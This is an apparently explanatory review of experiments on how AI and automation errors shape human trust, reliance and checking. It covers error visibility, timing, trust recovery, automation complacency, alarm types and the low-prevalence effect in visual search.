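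Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) show in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* how much it can matter whether errors fall on easy or hard tasks. Participants read 30 sentences from descriptions of laptops or jackets that people wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was right. Ten sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible, meaning that earlier readers had split about evenly between the two products. There were three groups of 45 people, and everyone saw 8 wrong labels, so the labels were 73% accurate in every group. The errors all fell on easy sentences in one group, difficult sentences in another, and impossible sentences in the third. Nobody told participants which labels were wrong, or whether a person or a machine had assigned them.

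Papenmeier and colleagues report how often participants accepted the labels on each kind of sentence. These figures can be used to estimate how many errors participants caught, assuming each group accepted correct labels about as often as the other groups did on the same sentences.

| Where the 8 errors fell | Errors rejected (estimate) | All labels accepted | Participants' estimate of accuracy |
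|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 99% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 50% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 36% | 86% | 78% |

Participants gave the lowest accuracy estimate to the labeller that made its errors on easy tasks. All three labellers' estimates differed significantly, even though their true accuracy was the same. But participants caught nearly all the easy errors and only about half of the difficult ones, and some explained that they accepted a label when in doubt. Those who saw the easy errors estimated the accuracy at 66%, close to the 64% of labels they had accepted. There is no sign that they counted an easy error as worse than other errors they noticed.

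Their estimate was below the true 73% because they also rejected some correct labels on the ambiguous sentences. In two other groups every label was correct, but participants thought the labels were less accurate when some sentences were ambiguous than when all were easy. People can therefore lose confidence in a system because they mistake its correct answers for errors.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on blatant mistakes, which they define as mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In the first, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but the effect was weaker when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. In two others, blatant mistakes made people less willing to use a predictive model for numerical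 estimates and a language model for reasoning problems than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. The remaining experiment suggested that blatant mistakes contribute to the algorithm aversion in a direct replication of an influential study. The source is a conference abstract that gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Users can infer different things about the rest of an AI's output from two equally wrong answers. A user who can recognise only the worst errors may have reason, after seeing one, to fear that they have missed others. More expertise reduces this problem because an expert can judge the rest of the output directly. This would explain why the effect weakened in the first experiment, though the abstract gives no explanation.

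Participants also avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. Dietvorst and colleagues had attributed algorithm aversion to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after the same mistake. Müller-Trede and colleagues' results suggest that some apparent algorithm aversion is an aversion to blatant mistakes, whether a person or an algorithm makes them. Dreyfuss and Raux's results on predictions about mathematics problems support this, since failing an easy problem lowered confidence in a person at least as much as it lowered confidence in ChatGPT.

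Visibility helps to explain why Anthis and colleagues found so little difference. Participants in the diagram experiment saw each prompt and its diagram, then read a summary of the failures, so a failure on a complex diagram was about as noticeable as one on a simple diagram. Müller-Trede and colleagues made some mistakes harder to spot than others, and Papenmeier and colleagues left participants to find the errors themselves, as people usually have to in ordinary use. An assistant that errs only on hard tasks may therefore keep more of its users' trust than an equally unreliable one that errs on easy tasks, because its users notice fewer of its mistakes.

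Dreyfuss and Raux told participants about each failure and still found that failures on easy tasks did more damage, so visibility cannot explain the whole effect. Their result may not conflict with that of Anthis and colleagues, however. A 5-point fall in the chance of success lowers the value of a $0.50 prize by 2.5 cents, or by 1.5 cents for someone whose prompts work 60% of the time. Anthis and colleagues estimated a difference of about one cent, with a standard error of about the same size. They had designed their experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the mathematics experiment. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the number of failures differed, but both experiments are compatible with a small extra penalty for errors on easy tasks.

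Dreyfuss and Raux found larger effects when they varied how strange a mistake looked. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood a question. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but the second mistake is much harder to understand. Dreyfuss and Raux picked pairs of conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words, and other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as less reasonable. Each participant saw either the more reasonable mistakes or the less reasonable ones.

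Unreasonable mistakes reduced trust 1.75 times as much as reasonable ones. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it. The difference in use was only just significant (p = 0.045), so the difference in link choice is better evidence (p = 0.005).

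The question stayed the same and both answers plainly failed, so task difficulty and the visibility of the error can't easily explain the result. Parents seem to have reacted to how little the answer resembled a human misunderstanding. The same chatbot had produced both kinds of answer, so the difference in trust did not reflect a difference in reliability. However, the users' wording differed within each pair, and participants may have excused Dewey more readily when the question seemed unclear.

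### When an obvious miss is also dangerous

The errors in these experiments harmed nobody, and most had little or no consequence for participants. Müller's study of train safety varied both how easy an error was to avoid and how much harm it could do. Each of its three experiments had 33 participants, mostly young adults. They watched sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, in which red highlights, placed by hand by Müller, marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected. They then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

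In the first experiment, participants gave an average rating of 95 when the AI had found everyone. The average fell to 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Obvious misses thus lowered ratings more, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. Even when the missed person was barely visible, ratings averaged only about 70.

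The missed person's position affected ratings most. Among the harder-to-see misses, participants gave an average rating of 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks. The gaps in the other two experiments were almost as large. Participants judged the AI partly on how much danger the person was in, even though an instruction video had told them that the AI could not assess danger and that its only job was to detect people.

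That may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the detector on a train, since a miss in front of the train could kill someone. But a supervisor who dismisses harmless misses could be ignoring the best available warning of a dangerous one. Renier and colleagues' participants read about a wrongly rejected applicant and reacted only slightly more strongly when the consequences were worse, so danger may matter more to people when they can see it. The difference may also come from the wording of the question, because asking how well an AI has "done its job" on a railway prompts people to think about collisions.

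Danger also makes the 12-point difference between obvious and understandable misses harder to interpret, because people who were hard to see were often far away, where a train might still have time to brake. The timing of the misses differed too. Many understandable misses came early in a sequence, before the person was close, while an obvious miss often meant that the AI had lost someone it had already detected. Participants frequently mentioned such losses when explaining their ratings. Müller acknowledges both problems and notes that railway or AI experts might have judged the system differently from lay people.

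The size of the difference depended on how Müller collected the ratings. Participants rated each image separately and then rated the sequence as a whole. Across the ten images, the separate ratings averaged 74.5 for sequences with understandable misses and 69.0 for those with obvious ones, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap in ratings of the whole sequence was more than twice as large, at 12.3 points. A reviewer who scores each output as it arrives may judge a system differently from one who looks back over the day and remembers its most obvious mistake.

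## Experiments on how trust falls and recovers over repeated use

A user who trusts an assistant less after it miscounts may forget the error by the next day or still avoid the assistant a month later. A single rating or choice does not show whether the loss of trust lasts, so some researchers measure trust after every trial, by asking for a rating or having participants bet on the system. In these experiments, trust often recovers within a few trials of a single error, but a run of errors can lower it for the rest of the session.

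### Trust from one trial to the next

John Lee and Neville Moray ran an early experiment of this kind using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or with automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, even a brief fault affected operators' trust over several trials. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounts for this lasting effect by calculating trust from its previous level, the plant's recent performance and any faults.

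Lee combined operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control, and their individual bias for or against automation to predict whether they would use the three controllers. This model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. Lee also found that operators monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it.

*User Trust Dynamics*, by Yu, Conway and colleagues, tracked how individual errors affected trust. Its 21 participants inspected drinking glasses with the help of a warning light, learned after each decision whether the glass was faulty, and then rated their trust in the light. They used four versions of the light, which were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, for 30 glasses each. On a scale from 0 (a participant's lowest rating) to 1 (their highest), one failure lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in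 a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing.

As in the beta calculation, this asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. One failure lowered trust about as much as four successes raised it, so trust should hold steady in a system that is right 80% of the time. Trust did hold up for the 80% version and fell for the 70% version. The steep loss after three failures in a row is less certain, because at these error rates only about 20 such runs should have occurred, mostly with the least accurate version.

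Each failure reduced trust less as participants gained experience, and trust settled after roughly 20 to 26 glasses. By then, average trust was higher for more accurate versions, increasing almost exactly in line with accuracy across the four. This shows that participants could tell better versions from worse ones, but it doesn't show that their trust was at the right level.

### Five confidently wrong answers

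In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested how a few confident but wrong answers affect people's trust in an AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

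Dhuliawala and colleagues simulated an AI that was normally right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45–85% when right and 20–55% when wrong. One group saw only such normal answers. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70–100%, then 45 more normal ones. Participants bet an average of 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. Five right answers with very low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

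Further groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers. The table shows what participants did after these answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
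| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer did not significantly lower participants' bets on their own judgments (p = 0.24). Seeing five did lower them, and the bets had not recovered by the end of the experiment, even though these participants could by then again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as those who had seen none. Even someone who read the confidence scores perfectly would be right only about 91% of the time, because the scores for right and wrong answers overlap.

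The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because a participant could also bet 10 cents that an answer was wrong. A low bet therefore shows doubt about whether the confidence scores are a good guide. Some lasting doubt was reasonable, because by the end a typical participant in the five-error group would have seen about 14 right and 5 wrong answers that had a confidence of at least 70%. Without the five errors, every such answer would have been right. But caution cost participants money, because anyone who is more likely right than wrong earns the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. Even participants who saw no confidently wrong answers bet well below that.

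In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question it had got wrong and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other. Distrust was therefore only partly specific to the type of question.

When distrust spreads from mathematics to trivia, trust can become less well calibrated, because users may reject good trivia answers. The trivia answers here were as reliable as before, so the loss of trust in them was unwarranted. But participants could not know that, and it was sensible to suspect that confidence scores that were unreliable in one subject might be unreliable in the other. Limiting distrust to one subject would be dangerous if the errors had a common cause, such as an assistant's tendency to lose text near the end of long documents. Participants also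 saw a label giving each question's type, whereas users of a real assistant have to decide for themselves which tasks belong together.

### Recovery after one bad result

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller compared how people recovered from the same bad advice when it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants managed flood protection and forecast a river's level ten times, losing money if they stacked too many or too few sandbags. They could revise each forecast after seeing the adviser's. The adviser's first forecast was so wrong that following it cost 30% of a participant's tokens, but the other nine were good. The analysis covered 87 people.

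The average weight on advice stayed roughly between 25% and 45% at the first, second and last forecasts in both groups, so the bad advice cannot have lowered trust in the algorithm by much. The change in weight from the first forecast to the second did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the expert. From the second forecast to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 28 to 32 percentage points more than the weight on the expert's, depending on the statistical controls.

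The size of that difference is very uncertain, since the larger estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 62 points. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave them good reason to treat the first forecast as an exception. Every participant received the bad advice, so the experiment cannot separate recovery from the ordinary effect of seeing an adviser do well.

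Robots can also regain trust quickly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. Violette and colleagues combined the two into a score from −5 (certain to prefer the coin) to +5 (certain to prefer the robot).

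The average score fell by 3.40 when the robot fumbled the bottle, but by 0.67 when it smoothly put a stapler in the bin instead. When it put a reusable flask in the bin, the score did not fall, and 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). If the pattern is real, people may be too forgiving of a system that does the wrong thing smoothly.

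After two successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had seen it fail outright still gave it a lower score than the others (3.88 against 4.58). This was reasonable, because they had seen one failure in three attempts. The bet was an easy test of recovery, since a robot only has to succeed more than half the time to be a better bet than a coin flip. Still, the quick recovery fits Dhuliawala and colleagues' finding that one error did little lasting damage to people's bets.

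### Why the timing of an error matters

A simple rule shows how the same error can have different effects early and late. Let trust run from 0 to 1, and let *s* and *f* be the learning rates for successes and failures:

after a success: new trust = old trust + s × (1 − old trust)

after a failure: new trust = old trust − f × old trust

With s = 0.1 and f = 0.2, each success closes a tenth of the gap to full trust, and each failure removes a fifth of existing trust. Because these rates are constant, each trial's effect on trust shrinks as more trials follow.

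*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a rule in which each success or failure changes trust less as the user gains experience. The rule is the beta calculation for a new or experienced user, except that it gives successes and failures different weights when adding them to their respective counts. Guo and Yang fitted it to the trust ratings of 39 people who had worked with simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials. For most people, the weight for failures was larger.

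The table shows trust over ten trials with one failure, on either the second or the ninth trial. For the weighted counts, trust starts at Beta(4, 1), each success adds 1, and each failure adds 2.

| Trust after | Fixed rates, early failure | Fixed rates, late failure | Weighted counts, early failure | Weighted counts, late failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Trial 1 | 82% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
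| Trial 2 | 66% | 84% | 63% | 86% |
| Trial 5 | 75% | 88% | 73% | 90% |
| Trial 8 | 82% | 91% | 79% | 92% |
| Trial 9 | 84% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Trial 10 | 85% | 76% | 81% | 81% |

With fixed rates, trust ends 9 points lower after the late failure than after the early one. With weighted counts, the order of the trials doesn't change final trust, but the early failure lowers trust by 21 points and the late one by only 12. Under both rules, someone who saw the early failure has less trust for most of the session.

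That can greatly affect reliance. Suppose a user relies on the system only when their trust is at least 75%. Under either rule, an early failure stops them from using it for the next four trials, while a late one stops them for one trial at most. If they also see no results while they aren't using it, their trust never recovers, like that of the firm that rejects an AI after a bad trial week.

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how the timing of an algorithm's errors affects people's reliance on it. A large early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, whereas a late one reduced it less and only temporarily. Timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions, possibly because people who can use part of a prediction don't have to abandon the algorithm when they trust it less.

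Trust ratings taken at the end of a session can miss an early loss of trust. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust while people operated a robot and found that ratings collected after the run did not reflect the trust people lost when reliability dropped early. In the table, too, trust ends slightly above where it started after an early failure. In a student experiment presented at a conference of the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, as the fixed-rate rule predicts, but they followed its advice equally closely in both cases. The students suggested that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

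Neither rule covers everything that affects trust. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Guo and Yang also identified three kinds of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, so an average trust curve may describe few individuals well.

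The rules also show that stable trust need not be accurate. Under both of them, trust settles around

reliability × success weight ÷ [reliability × success weight + (1 − reliability) × failure weight]

where the learning rates take the place of the weights in the fixed-rate rule. Someone who gives failures twice the weight of successes will settle at about 82% for a system that is right 90% of the time, however long they use it.

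### Apologies, promises and explanations

A robot or chatbot can also try to regain trust by talking. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, cite evidence that a robot can repair trust by apologising or promising to do better, if it does so at the right moment. In the emergency evacuation experiments they cite, attempts to repair trust failed when the robot made them immediately after its mistake. The robot did regain trust when it waited until people next had to decide whether to follow it, and then told them its route was faster than the marked exits.

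Results from experiments on trust repair vary widely. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) attributes some of this variation to differences between people and some to details of the experiments, such as how often the system attempts a repair and when researchers measure trust.

A successful repair may raise trust without making it more accurate. An apology does not make a robot more reliable, so if a robot works 60% of the time and trust in it has fallen to 60%, an apology that raises trust to 80% makes that trust less accurate. The same increase would make trust more accurate if the robot worked 90% of the time. Extra trust could be dangerous in an emergency, where, as Nayyar and Wagner note, people tend to follow robots that have already performed badly. Yet Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust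 in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task, so people's reliance on a robot in an emergency may not reflect how much trust they have lost.

Explanations have the same weakness unless they help people predict errors. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who knew why an automated aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. In Violette and colleagues' study, by contrast, a robot's successes restored confidence in it without an apology, and those successes were real evidence that it could do the task. Researchers could better test a trust repair by fixing the system for only some participants and checking whether an apology or explanation raises trust only in that group.

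### Correcting the errors

Users often have to fix an AI's mistakes, which gives them more time to think about those mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how giving feedback affects people's opinion of a system whose accuracy stays at 80%. In their first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed 90 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system was learning from their feedback, though it was not.

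People who redrew the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting errors also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but they report that neither effect was significant in this experiment (p = 0.050 for accuracy). Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. In all groups, estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round of images and the last.

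In two further experiments, by contrast, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy rose from round to round, although it was again always 80%. The participants, 144 online workers and 94 students, checked whether the AI had correctly classified textbook passages as history or computer science. It made no significant difference whether they gave no feedback, corrected the classification, or also changed the list of words that supposedly justified it.

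Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box draws attention to a plain error, while choosing the most relevant words is a matter of opinion and feels more like teaching the system. This difference may explain why feedback seemed harmful only in the first experiment, but not why estimates rose in the other two, because they also rose among people who gave no feedback. The tasks also differed in other ways, including how obvious the errors were. In all three experiments, people's opinion of the system changed gradually while its accuracy stayed the same, so a gradual change in trust is not evidence that users are learning how reliable a system is.

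### Beyond a single session

These experiments were short. Dhuliawala and colleagues' task took about 7 minutes on average, Yu and colleagues' took 45 minutes, and the drone task took about an hour. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust. If so, people who use an assistant a few times a week may regain trust after an error more easily than participants who face 45 more questions straight away. But these users also see fewer successes in the same amount of time, and they rarely learn for certain whether an answer was right.

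Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, point out that research on trust in automation typically covers only hours or days and assumes that trust converges. They argue that over longer periods, small disturbances might lead trust to different endpoints. Two colleagues with the same assistant could then settle into opposite habits because one happened to see it miscount a list on the first day.

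## Monitoring experiments: whether seeing a failure makes people check more

After an assistant miscounts something, a user's trust in it may recover while they still read its drafts more closely than before. A trust rating would not show this closer reading, but human-factors researchers have measured checking directly for decades. In a typical experiment, a participant runs several tasks at once, as a pilot or plant operator does, while an automated aid handles one of them and occasionally fails. The researchers count how many failures the participant catches, and some also log every gauge the participant opens.

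In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

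After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants caught failures very efficiently in both conditions. They were evidently able to see the malfunctions, but when reliability was constant they turned their attention to their manual tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues were the first to measure how this effect, called automation complacency, changes performance.

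Changes in reliability probably kept people alert because ten minutes of good performance didn't guarantee another ten. The number of failures is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since some of the constant routines failed more often than the variable one. People seem to get used to a steady rate of failure, even a high one. But these participants encountered many failures, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a single one.

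### One failure and the two hours after it

A laboratory in Berlin has studied single failures with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurs, an alarm goes off and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The participant can accept the diagnosis or first check it against the raw data by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers know which readings are necessary to verify each diagnosis, so they can calculate the share of necessary readings a participant opened. Participants also have to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

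People can accept a false diagnosis from the aid (a commission error) or overlook a fault because the aid raised no alarm (an omission error). Both count as automation bias. Complacency is one cause, but someone can also check everything and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared how people responded to an automated aid's first and second false diagnoses. The same experiment had appeared in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The participants were 88 engineering students who had learned to diagnose faults by hand. The researchers told them all that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

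For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was false. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by another false one. The other students had the same schedule without the early failure, so the false diagnosis at the end was their first.

The early failure sharply lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the two-hour groups, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They skipped about a third as many readings and took no longer to decide. The difference in checking did not shrink significantly over the session. Lee found that operators monitored a controller more when they distrusted it, but here the extra checking continued after most of the distrust had gone.

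The early failure also made students less likely to follow the false diagnosis at the end.

| | Followed it after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The difference between the totals is statistically significant. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. That is true of how many readings people opened, but the evidence that they remained better at catching errors is weak. Almost all of the difference comes from the students tested after half an hour. After two hours, 2 students followed the false diagnosis in the group that had been checking more all along, and 3 did in the other group. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted.

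### Looking without seeing

More checking did not always help because some people looked at the right readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Four of the 5 could not report them correctly, and three of them remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the data contradicted it.

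This was even more common in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed the aid's first false diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the data conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

The students had learned a checking routine and could carry it out while thinking about something else. Similarly, a lawyer who opens every case an assistant cites but only glances at the titles would look as diligent in a log as one who reads them all.

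### Practising with failures

If seeing one failure makes people check more, trainers could include failures in practice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants and the same kind of simulation. Those who had experienced failures during training later verified the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, but this is only about five people, too few to tell whether the training also prevented this error.

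The extra checking was also limited to the aid's diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* seems to be an earlier report of the same experiment. It found that participants who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more closely, but paid no more attention to the gauges while the aid was reporting no fault.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tried the opposite kind of training. They told 23 engineering students that the aid might fail. For about half of them, it also failed to raise an alarm for 2 of the 10 faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew. In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

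| | Met missed alarms in training | Only told that the aid might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

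Experiencing two missed alarms in practice did a lot to prepare people for the first missed alarm in the main session, but the general warning did little. The difference was gone by the second missed alarm, so the other group seems to have learned the same lesson from the first. The benefit of the training was therefore that people learned earlier. That could be the main reason to train people in a real control room, where the first missed alarm may be the one that does the damage.

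None of this helped with the false diagnosis. Both groups had opened about the same share of the relevant readings, and about three-quarters of each group followed the aid. The people who caught the false diagnosis had been checking more closely from the start. They had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as desirable because it means people can distinguish a system's weak functions from its strong ones. It was justified here because the researchers had scheduled the missed alarms and the false diagnosis separately, so the two had no common cause. The result differs from what Dhuliawala and colleagues found for bets on an AI's answers, where more than half of the lost confidence spread between mathematics and trivia, in either direction. Doubt may spread more easily than checking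 because checking every function takes time. But Bahner and colleagues had only about a dozen people in each group, so they could have missed a modest spillover.

### False alarms and missed alarms

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed that these errors affect different behaviours. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in the narrow sense used in this research, is not checking the raw data while the alarm is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, so that people respond slowly or eventually ignore the alarm. Failures to sound should reduce reliance, so that people watch the raw data themselves and have less attention for other tasks.

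*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to report it. Some students had no alarm to help them, and some had a perfect one. Others had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the other 40 trials, or one that never went off wrongly but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%), and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

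The first of these imperfect alarms never missed a failure, but its warnings were correct only 40 times out of 72. An ideal operator would ignore the gauge until the alarm sounded and then check it. The alarm that missed failures gave only correct warnings, but when it was silent, the gauge was fine only 40 times out of 72. An ideal operator would act on each warning at once and watch the gauge the rest of the time.

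Students whose alarm missed failures acted on essentially every correct warning and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm had missed. Their wariness also led them to report a failure in about 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong, compared with about 7% for students with the perfect alarm.

Students whose alarm gave false warnings did worse. They accepted 35% of the false warnings and rejected 7% of the correct ones. They also steered less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where the alarm didn't sound. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were watching the gauge in those trials, although the alarm had never missed a failure. False alarms had thus reduced both compliance and reliance. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.04 for these students, 2.61 for those whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for those with no alarm, so an alarm that gave false warnings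 made students worse at telling real failures from normal readings than having no alarm.

There were only about eight students in each group, and few real alarms are wrong 40% of the time. But the result shows that seeing errors can make people look more and detect less. It also suggests a problem with learning from visible errors. Suppose an AI assistant flags risky clauses in contracts. When it flags a harmless clause, the lawyer has to deal with the warning and will probably notice the mistake. But when it misses a dangerous clause, the lawyer will notice only by reading that clause anyway. So the lawyer is least likely to see the errors that would teach them to read the unflagged clauses.

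### When errors are rare

People who do keep checking face another problem as a system improves. When the things they are looking for become rare, they miss a larger share of them. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage task in which participants missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, look at fewer of the objects in each image. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

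*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' decision criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards saying that nothing was there. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. The direction of the shift is clear, but its true size may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

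This shift can be reasonable. If missing a wrong output is exactly as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.53, makes the fewest mistakes by catching only about 25% of wrong outputs when one in ten is wrong, and about 1% when one in a hundred is wrong. When errors are this rare, trying to catch more of them would mostly add false rejections. The shift becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false rejection, as it is with bombs and tumours, and people don't adjust enough for that.

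Feedback makes the effect larger. In experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, the shift was about one standard deviation larger than in those without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that searchers learn how rare targets are when they are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing. In some related tasks, such as classifying items one at a time, people who got no feedback did the opposite and applied a category more widely as real examples became rarer. People who review AI output seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much their judgments shift.

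Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried, including making searchers work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped searchers find more rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

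### Errors planted on purpose

Many countries require airports to do something similar. Their X-ray machines insert fictitious weapons or explosives into images of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. When a screener spots one, the machine immediately reveals that it was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

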